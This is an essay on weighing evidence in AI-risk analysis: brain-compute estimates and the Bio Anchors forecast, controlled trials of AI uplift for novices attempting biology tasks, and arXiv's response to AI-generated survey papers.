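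It is also often unclear whether a bias makes people overestimate or underestimate a risk. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Yudkowsky infers that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction, since nobody can remember one. But he also cites a study in which people greatly overestimated how many deaths come from rare causes. Davies and Roy-Stang add that someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overestimate the danger of AI. Critch writes that scope insensitivity could also lead to either error.

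An analyst can find a bias to explain away almost any opinion about AI. Yudkowsky warns that every uncomfortable truth will seem to match some known psychological error. He advises readers to refute an opponent's factual claims before discussing the opponent's psychology.

A failed replication does little harm if an analyst used the finding only as a reason to have someone else check a forecast, because the check was worthwhile anyway. It would do much more harm if the analyst had doubled the estimated risk to correct for optimism bias. Neither Critch nor Yudkowsky makes such a numerical correction.

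### How many operations a brain performs

Since the 1980s, some forecasters have used figures from neuroscience to try to work out when computers will match the human brain. They usually measure computing power in *floating-point operations per second* (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division.

The most thorough estimate is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Joseph Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy rather than neuroscience, consulted more than 30 experts. He finds it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the probability that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%.

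His main method is to count signals between neurons. A neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to other neurons through connections called synapses. He multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes each one receives per second and by the number of operations needed to represent each spike.

| Quantity | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
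| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The evidence for the firing rate comes partly from the brain's energy supply. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex have enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per second, and that a rate of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Many older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed far higher rates, often around 100 per second. Researchers who record from living brains may also overestimate the average because their instruments tend to pick up the most active cells. The experts Carlsmith consulted nevertheless tended to use 1 to 10, and a rate of 10 would raise the upper end of his range to 10¹⁸.

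The number of operations per spike is harder to settle. One operation is enough if a spike just adds a fixed amount to the voltage of the receiving neuron. But the channels at a synapse open and close over several milliseconds, and the exact timing may affect whether the receiving neuron fires. In 2010, Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that modeling this alone takes at least 40 operations per spike. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought that a model could summarize these details with little computation or leave them out.

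Experts also disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Some start from simple models that have worked and ask for a reason to add more detail, while others start from the full biological complexity and ask for proof that a detail doesn't matter. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has a complete working model of even a very simple nervous system. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, they still couldn't build a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

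The older literature makes estimates of the brain's computing power look better established than they are. Carlsmith lists nine, published between 1989 and 2017, that multiply synapses by firing rates in much the same way. They range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, in various units, and differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they use. If the method is wrong, all nine are wrong, so they aren't independent confirmations.

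Other methods avoid that problem but have weaknesses of their own. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs 10⁹ calculations per second to do the work of the retina, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. This assumes that the rest of the brain resembles the retina. Anders Sandberg calculated an upper limit from physics. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and each operation that erases information must use at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so the brain can't perform more than roughly 7 × 10²¹ such operations per second, however its neurons work. (Sandberg's own limit is 1.6 × 10²², because he used a lower figure for the minimum energy.)

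In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to *emulate* a brain, or copy its mechanisms in software. Their figures range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for a simulation of individual molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most participants seemed to expect that a successful emulation would need a level of detail that takes between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

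### From a brain estimate to a date

Carlsmith wrote his report partly to supply figures for his colleague Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when companies would be able to train a transformative AI system. In that 2020 forecast, usually called "Biological Anchors", she estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system and how quickly the available computing power was growing.

Training a system takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture but needed about 10¹⁹ to train. Cotra therefore couldn't compare the brain's FLOP/s directly with existing computers. A simple way to turn the rate into a training total is to multiply it by 30 years of learning, or about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, this gives 10²⁴ operations. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about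 10²³ to train. The lower end of Carlsmith's range gives a total of only 10²², less than GPT-3 used, yet GPT-3 was clearly far from matching a person.

AI systems evidently need much more practice than people do, but nobody knew how much more. Cotra therefore used several guesses, or anchors, and took a weighted average. Some combined the brain estimate with planning horizons ranging from seconds to years, because a system that learns from the results of year-long plans needs far more computing for each lesson. Another anchor used all the computing done by animal brains during evolution.

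Whatever the anchor, the date follows from the same formula. If training requires *C* operations, the largest affordable training run today has *C*₀, and this grows by a factor of *g* every year, the wait in years is

log₁₀(*C*/*C*₀) / log₁₀(*g*)

If *C* is proportional to the brain estimate, multiplying the estimate by ten adds 1/log₁₀(*g*) years, regardless of how much practice the system needs. With fivefold growth a year, this is about 1.4 years, so raising the estimate from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ adds 5.7 years. The next table also shows results for two other growth rates, taken from the later history of the forecast.

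| Growth per year | Delay per factor of ten | Delay for Carlsmith's full range | Time to grow by a factor of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 years | 7.2 years | 21.6 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 5.7 years | 17.2 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.0 year | 3.9 years | 11.7 years |

Even if the disputed number is ten thousand times too high, correcting it would shift any forecast that uses it by less than a decade at any of these rates, because computing grows exponentially.

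This calculation leaves out several things that could make the brain estimate matter more. A larger model may also need more training data. If the data must grow in proportion to the model, the required computing rises with the square of the brain estimate, and the difference of 5.7 years becomes 11.4. Computing also can't keep growing fivefold a year for long, since ten years of that would multiply it by almost ten million. If growth slowed to 50% a year, a tenfold increase would take 5.7 years.

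The calculation also uses the brain's total as the amount of computing a machine needs, which Carlsmith is careful not to do. He compares the brain to an old bridge whose bricks someone counts before building a new one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better engineer might use fewer, and a builder with enough bricks may still not know how to build a bridge. His figures also exclude memory and the speed at which data move inside a computer, which can limit a real machine more than its FLOP/s.

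### What became of the forecast

Cotra's forecast centered on the 2050s, but in 2022 she moved her own estimate to 2040. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that her reasoning was mostly sound but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

Alexander mainly blames the forecast's assumption about *algorithmic progress*, the rate at which researchers find ways to get the same result with less computing. In his figures, Cotra expected an improvement of about 30% a year, and the real rate was about 200%. He doesn't blame the brain estimate, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly canceled out, and the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor for a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days.

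Growth in "effective" computing is the growth in the amount of computing multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Alexander gives a forecast of 3.6-fold a year and actual growth of 10.7-fold, based on data that Epoch AI collected and John Crox used in a 2025 review. By these numbers, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale, and faster growth in hardware, spending and the length of training runs accounts for the rest.

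Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less computing, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months. She knew of one other systematic study but chose not to examine it in detail.

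A halving every 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark like this one, but not at a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. The argument was sensible, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task. This finding was not in the literature in 2020, so better reading would not have prevented the error, although more time on the question might have made Cotra less confident.

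So although the forecast included a disputed number from neuroscience, it went wrong because of a little-studied number from computer science. The neuroscience number may still be wrong, because nobody has yet trained the kind of system that Cotra was forecasting and the true training requirement remains unknown. Alexander can't tell whether the average of her anchors was good judgment or good luck. With the corrected growth rates, a later version of the model gives a forecast of 2030 for AGI, but this still depends on similar estimates of the computing required.

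### Whether a wide range covers the disagreement

Carlsmith and Cotra could answer that disputed inputs do no harm if the analyst states a wide enough range. Any reader can see from a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ that the science is unsettled, and Carlsmith adds that there is no consensus in neuroscience or anywhere else.

The workshop poll that Sandberg and Bostrom reported gave a range that begins at 10¹⁸, above the upper end of Carlsmith's. Part of the reason is that the participants were asked about copying a brain, which may require many details that a machine can do without if it only has to perform the same tasks. The selection of experts may also have contributed. The workshop participants had chosen to attend a meeting on brain emulation, and Carlsmith admits that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low numbers. If an analyst replaced 10¹⁵ with the middle of the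 workshop's range, about 3 × 10²¹, fivefold growth would put the date more than nine years later. An analyst who had read only one of these sources might not know about the other range.

A range also covers only the inputs that the analyst allows to vary. Suppose that in 2020 an analyst thought that AGI required 10¹² times as much effective computing as was available, give or take a factor of 100 for uncertainty about the brain, and that effective computing would grow exactly 3.6-fold a year. The forecast would have been 2038 to 2045. At the growth rate that Alexander reports, the same central requirement gives a date around 2032, well outside that range. The 10,000-fold range for the brain would have made the forecast look cautious, but it would not have accounted for an error in the growth rate.

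The real model had a similar fault. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, criticized it for using single values instead of distributions for the rate of algorithmic progress and the price of computing. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the one forecasters now consider most likely.

An error in the growth rate also matters more the further away the target is, because it accumulates every year. If computing grows 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, a system that needs 100 times today's computing is delayed by 1.7 years, and one that needs 10¹² times as much is delayed by ten. A tenfold error in the brain estimate, by contrast, moves the date by the same number of years whether the target is near or far, as long as growth stays constant.

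Psychological evidence suggests that people set ranges for uncertain quantities too narrowly. Yudkowsky describes a study in which participants gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. Of 1,000 answers, 426 fell outside the ranges, when only about 20 should have. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it failed, each giving a range they were 50% sure contained the answer. All seven ranges missed. If their errors had been independent and their confidence justified, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

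This may not apply to neuroscientists estimating operations per spike, since that would again mean carrying a finding from one field to another. Yudkowsky does give an example from AI, using his own forecast. He had once given a 90% chance that somebody would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. In the chapter he calls this "complete gibberish" and asks where he got the numbers.

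## Studies of whether AI helps novices with biological weapons

Cotra and Carlsmith could start from published estimates of the brain's computing power, but people who warned in 2023 that chatbots could help amateurs make biological weapons had almost no measurements. They did have an experiment, which several policy papers cited.

They did not measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do with an AI system than similar people do with a comparison group's resources, such as the internet alone. If 10 out of 100 people complete a task with a search engine, and 15 out of 100 complete it when they also have a chatbot, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or 1.5-fold. A chatbot's answers can look alarming and still provide no uplift, because a search engine may lead people to the same information.

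### The demonstrations of 2023

In June 2023, Soice and colleagues reported an experiment in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* ("Dual-use" research can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.) They asked three groups of students without graduate training in science to use chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named possible pathogens and gave general advice on obtaining them. No group looked for the same information with a search engine.

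Gopal and colleagues ran a similar experiment that year with people who knew some biology. They questioned Llama 2, a model that anyone can download, and a version whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The participants found several, but not all, of the items on a checklist the researchers had compiled from published sources. This study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

In November 2023, a critic using the name 1a3orn posted *Propaganda or Science* on LessWrong after following every citation about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. That policy paper, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download.

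Some of the cited works only described what AI models could do in chemistry with tools that experts had built for them. Others were statements by Anthropic, which had spent more than 150 hours testing its models with biosecurity experts. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could help a malicious user work faster than the internet alone would, and that the effect was probably small but growing. 1a3orn considered this the best of the cited evidence, but Anthropic had not published the data. Another cited work was a review with no experiments. Its author left open how much better chatbots are than search engines at teaching dangerous topics, and called the risks "still largely speculative".

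The remaining support was the experiment with the students. The policy paper cited it twice, and the review, a report from the Center for AI Safety, and a statement from a meeting on biosecurity cited it too. To someone counting citations, this would have looked like broad agreement, much as the nine older estimates of the brain's computing power look like nine confirmations.

1a3orn proposed two tests for evidence that AI helps novices with biological weapons. It should show that people can't easily get the same information elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what stops them from making a weapon. Nuclear weapons fail the second test because the main obstacle to building one is getting the uranium.

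In the discussion of 1a3orn's critique, a commenter disputed its description of the policy paper as an argument for banning powerful open models, quoting a footnote that says the paper does not claim existing models are already too risky. In the same discussion, one of Gopal's co-authors conceded that a control group with a search engine would have made their study more rigorous, and that the study did not show that current models increase the risk. The team had considered such a group beforehand and decided against it. The co-author still expected future models to increase the risk, because they work as cheap expert tutors and not just as stores of information.

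### The first comparisons with the internet

Within three months, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) published the missing comparison, a study by the research organization RAND, as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They recruited 15 groups of three people (Walsh, 2024). The groups played malicious actors planning a hypothetical attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024). RAND summarized the result as no measurable change in the risk. According to DailyAI, the groups with a model produced marginally less viable plans, and no group's plan would have worked. Mouton warned that future models might still close the gap in knowledge.

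OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) a week later. Its researchers randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Each participant completed five written tasks, and graders who did not know who had used the model scored the answers from 1 to 10. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. With 25 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so this one could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

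The experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, but this may be because only the experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions without refusing.

OpenAI says its conclusion differs from RAND's and suggests several reasons, including its larger sample and the unrestricted model. But the two results hardly conflict, because both are compatible with a small benefit that neither team could reliably detect. The difference is mostly in the wording. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "may increase" experts' access to information, and RAND wrote that the models had not measurably changed the risk. Someone who quotes only one of these sentences can make the January 2024 evidence sound either worrying or reassuring. Walsh advised treating both studies as starting points for better research rather than as definitive.

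### The trial with 153 novices

People who can write a plan may not be able to carry it out, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a laboratory. Most earlier laboratory studies had been pilots with ten participants or fewer. This study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many people would complete all three of the core tasks.

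Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the trial does not show that AI reduced people's success rate, and it does not rule out that AI doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

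Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A benefit is more likely than not, but AI could also reduce success by a quarter. The participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives 16 of 17.) These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a group that is ahead at one step of a procedure will probably be ahead at the next.

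Forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 of them to predict the result before anyone knew it. The median forecast was that 27% of participants would finish with AI and 12% without it. Virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 16% and 8%, but they too greatly overestimated how much AI would help.

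Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### How uplift can be both 1.4-fold and fourfold

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Their interval, 2.63 to 6.87, begins just above the upper end of Hong's. If the two teams had measured the same thing, at least one of the results would probably be wrong.

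Both teams used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the models don't explain the difference. But Zhang's participants answered questions and wrote code at a computer, and did no laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

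The highest possible ratio also differs between studies. In Hong's trial, 55% of the people without AI succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks. Even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the uplift would have been only 1.8-fold. A fourfold uplift is possible only if at most a quarter of the comparison group succeed, so the figure depends on how difficult the researchers make the task as well as on how much the AI helps.

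Zhang and colleagues had far fewer participants. Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people who could program did coding tasks, usually one each. The models often scored higher alone than people did with their help, which suggests that the participants didn't know how to use them well. If so, the uplift could grow as people gain practice, even if the models stay the same.

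A more serious disagreement is about why the laboratory novices failed. One explanation is that they lacked *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people pick up by doing something and can't easily put into words. Hong's participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But more than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, which supposedly depends on tacit knowledge.

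In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts of participants' conversations with the models. They and their colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 were more accurate. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on lack of laboratory experience as a protection.

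A risk analyst needs to know which explanation matters more. If novices failed mostly because they lacked manual skill, better chatbots will help them only a little. If they failed because of bad advice, the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date.

### How quickly the results age

According to one of the trial's authors, writing for the AI testing organization METR (2026), four leading models appeared during the eight-week trial. Participants received two new models, on days 28 and 35 of the 39. Hong and colleagues posted their paper six months after the last session. At that summer's pace, about a dozen more models would have appeared by then. The paper's title includes "Mid-2025", which at least makes it harder to cite as a finding about AI in general. The delay also affects reports that summarize such trials, including the International AI Safety Report.

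Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with models from 2026. The forecasters expected 7% of the group with AI to finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Developers have published assessments of newer models, but these do not repeat the trial. In Anthropic's 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans with the model than with the internet alone, although even the best plans were not fully viable. The test did not measure whether novices could do the laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks on interpreting laboratory data, but they test AI agents rather than people using them.

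Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans, but did no laboratory work, using either Reflection's model Beam or another developer's model, Kimi K3. The plans written with Beam scored lower. This is relevant to whether releasing Beam adds to a danger that Kimi K3 already poses, but it doesn't measure how much Beam helps novices compared with using the internet alone. If Kimi K3 made novices five times as successful as they would be with the internet alone, Beam could score lower and still triple their success.

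| Study | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams of three | Internet | Viability of a plan | No measurable difference |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet | Accuracy of written answers | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet | Core laboratory tasks completed | 5.2% against 6.6% |
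| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet | Accuracy on computer tasks | 4.16-fold |
| Reflection | Small group of novices | Another AI model | Score of a written plan | Lower |

The next model may overturn a finding that AI doesn't help novices. Evidence that it does help should last longer, because newer models are unlikely to be less capable, though developers may restrict what they answer. The results for people without AI also remain useful. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how many novices could do such work at all, and METR considers the 6.6% baseline one of its main contributions. Such baselines will become harder to measure, since researchers already had to block search engines' AI summaries to get an internet-only group.

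### Which errors reading could have prevented

Failure to read earlier work explains little of this history. No controlled study had been published when the policy papers of 2023 appeared, so their authors could not have overlooked one. The best candidate for a neglected work is a paper by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, who argued that developing a working weapon is a far greater obstacle than obtaining the basic knowledge. 1a3orn found no mention of it on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or the institute's own website. The policy authors may still have read it, but they would have had good reason to discuss it.

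Overstated citations did more damage. The student experiment's methods showed that it had no comparison group, and the review openly described the risks as speculative. People who cited the work left out these qualifications. A better search would not have helped, because they had already found the papers. They or a reviewer needed to open each one and check what the participants' results had been compared with.

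Citing the January 2024 studies today as proof that AI doesn't help with biological weapons is the opposite error. The studies are almost three years old and tested even older models, and Mouton explicitly warned against using them this way. This error can happen even when nobody has missed a paper or exaggerated one, because the citation may have been accurate when it was first written. An analyst can guard against it by recording the date and the models next to every result, and by checking for newer trials before using the result again.

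### Acting before good evidence exists

Developers and governments can't always wait for a trial's results. In June 2025, a week before Hong's participants started work, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some of its next models to reach the "high" risk level for helping people with little scientific training. In an account of its precautions, OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological threat event occurred before deciding how much protection was enough. The trial's results came out eight months later. The UK government didn't wait for a positive laboratory result either. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that it has committed £100 million to an AI Biosecurity Lab.

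A rough calculation supports this attitude. The forecasters said that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, they would raise their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. If such an outbreak costs $1 trillion, the extra 0.4 percentage points add $4 billion to that year's expected loss. A precaution that costs much less could be worthwhile even if a fivefold uplift is unlikely. The same calculation is a reason to run more trials. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, and METR proposes running one about every six months. METR also recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

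The case for precaution is strongest for models that anyone can download, because a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers but can't recall copies that other people already have. 1a3orn replies that restrictions have downsides too. If open models helped researchers find cures for several cancers sooner, that could outweigh even a considerable increase in attacks, so a serious policy paper has to estimate both the benefits and the added attacks.

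The policy case did not need the student experiment. In 2023 it could have rested on the points that nobody had yet measured uplift, that models were improving quickly and that their developers could not take back a release. That argument would still have held after the RAND and OpenAI studies a few months later, and readers would have known which measurement to wait for.

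## Survey articles and arXiv's limits on them

Few analysts can read every study on a question, so most begin with a *survey* (also called a review), an article whose authors collect and explain existing research instead of reporting new results. Surveys also help people search. A psychologist who has never heard of "reward hacking" can't look it up, but can find the term and the main papers on it in a survey of AI safety problems. Someone with an idea for a new safeguard can check whether anyone has already proposed it and what the objections were. However, people who rely on the same survey all miss whatever its authors missed.

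### Three surveys of AI risk

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* came out in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, at the end of 2014. It summarizes why AGI might cause a catastrophe, then reviews the proposed responses, grouping them into measures for society (such as regulation), external constraints on the AI (such as confining it), and designs meant to make it safe from the inside.

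Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter wrote *AGI Safety Literature Review* as an accessible, up-to-date collection of references. The review lists the known safety problems and recent work on solving them, and also covers public policy and predictions of when AGI will arrive. They posted it in May 2018, a month before OpenAI introduced its first GPT model.

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. The report covers what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage them. It came out in February 2026, the same month as the laboratory trial with 153 novices, so its writers had presumably finished before they could read the trial's results. They knew that a yearly report would fall behind, and had published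 two shorter updates since the first edition in January 2025.

None of the three is a systematic review, because the authors chose their sources by judgment. If a paper is missing, readers can't tell whether the authors didn't know about it or thought it unimportant.

How fast a survey goes out of date depends on how fast its subject grows. If a literature grows steadily by a fraction *g* every year, a survey that covered all of it at the start covers this share after *t* years:

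1/(1 + *g*)ᵗ

paulgp found a growth rate of 18% a year for machine-learning papers. At that rate, a survey that was complete in 2018 would cover 27% of the literature eight years later. At 30% a year, it would cover 12%. Some of a survey's contents go out of date faster than others. A 2014 argument about whether people could keep a clever system confined may still be worth reading, but a 2025 measurement of what chatbots can do is probably too low now.

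### AI-written surveys

Language models have made it very easy to write surveys more often. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* that this obvious remedy has made the problem worse. They compare the effect of AI-written surveys on researchers' attention to a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers send a website so many requests that real visitors can't get through.

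A search of arXiv's computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 found 10,063 with words such as "survey", "review", "overview" or "taxonomy" in the title, an average of about 170 a month. The number rose every year, and faster from about 2022–2023, when ChatGPT and its first competitors appeared. Counting by title is crude, since "review" also appears in titles about product reviews or peer review, and some surveys use none of these words.

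To estimate how much of the writing came from AI, they ran the papers through a free program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. The average score jumped after 2022. Two other detection programs, DeTeCtive and MAGE, also showed faster growth after that year.

| Detector | Rise in average score, 2020–2022 | Rise in average score, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive | 36% | 86% |
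| MAGE | 37% | 161% |

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so nearly all of the first rise happened before anyone could use it. Few people wrote papers with earlier language models. The detectors were probably also picking up something else, such as a change in subject matter or academic style, and this may account for part of the later rise too.

Lin and colleagues also counted authors who had posted more than three surveys in one month with fewer than two collaborators, and found more of them every year. Some had published little or nothing in the fields they reviewed. More than five surveys appeared within about a month on the Model Context Protocol, a new standard for connecting language models to other software.

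The surveys also resembled each other more than earlier ones had. Lin and colleagues compared ten recent surveys of one machine-learning topic and found that any two shared 60–70% of their references on average. Pre-2022 surveys of similar topics shared less than 40%. The overlap could be innocent, because people who review a subject that is only months old have few papers to choose from. Lin and colleagues accept that it doesn't prove an AI wrote the surveys, but suspect that the surveys' authors relied on the same model or the same earlier summaries.

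If they are right, readers can no longer find the gaps in one survey by comparing it with another, because both will omit the papers that the model tends to leave out. Readers may also see a dozen surveys and wrongly conclude that the subject is well studied.

A quick summary is useful even if a machine wrote it, which is one defense of these surveys, but anyone with a chatbot can now produce one on demand that is newer than a survey posted last year. Lin and colleagues conclude that a survey worth posting has to do more, for instance by explaining why some methods worked and others didn't. They want authors to disclose their use of AI, and conferences to have a senior reviewer judge each survey. They also want research communities to replace one-off surveys with continually updated ones, in which a language model adds new papers and experts correct and organize the result.

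### Peer review before posting

arXiv took a blunter approach. In October 2025 it announced that authors in computer science could post surveys and position papers (articles that argue for an opinion) only if a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Authors must submit proof of this, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

In the announcement, which SoylentNews quotes at length, arXiv says it once received few computer science surveys, mostly written by senior researchers at a publication's request. It had never officially accepted this type of article, but moderators let the good ones through. By 2025 hundreds were arriving every month, and most were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Reviewing them left the volunteer moderators less time for papers reporting new research. Other fields may adopt the same rule if they have the same problem.

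An annotated bibliography can still be valuable. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's 2018 survey was little more than that, but readers could trust its selection of papers because all three worked in the field. arXiv's moderators can't check the expertise behind hundreds of reading lists a month, so arXiv now leaves that check to journals and conferences.

The rule delays surveys. If peer review takes six months and the literature grows by 18% a year, even a survey that was complete when submitted will lack 8% of the literature when it reaches arXiv. Authors may also struggle to get a survey reviewed because, according to Lin and colleagues, AI conferences typically don't accept surveys. Lin and colleagues suggest a dedicated journal and a prize for the best survey. The rule also covers position papers, so it affects criticism of the field itself. Lin and colleagues' article is a position paper, as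 is the one in which Karl and colleagues complained that nobody publishes replications.

### A one-year ban for unchecked text

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission of any kind contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. According to 404 Media, his examples were references to works that don't exist and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to change the summary or a reminder to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. He reasoned that if the authors didn't notice these, readers can't trust anything else in the paper.

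arXiv does not forbid authors to use AI. ETV Bharat (2026) describes the procedure for punishing careless use. A moderator has to flag the paper, and a section chair has to confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes the penalty. One offense is enough, but authors can appeal.

Dietterich wrote that after a ban, authors would have to get every paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). He said arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work in "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. He also described the ban as enforcement of existing content rules, not a new rule.

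Critics question both the fairness and the effect of the ban. The Croatian magazine Bug reports fears that unreliable AI detectors would lead arXiv to punish innocent people, especially junior researchers. Dietterich granted that detection could be biased but said arXiv had to protect its integrity. A made-up reference is at least easier to confirm than a suspicion about writing style, because anyone can look for the paper.

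Another worry is that someone could list a colleague as co-author without asking and get both of them banned. arXiv holds all authors responsible for a paper, but Sigurðsson says this applies only to those who agreed to be listed. He calls adding someone secretly "a major academic misconduct" that arXiv would usually report to the person's institution. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without permission, arXiv will leave the main punishment to the collaboration.

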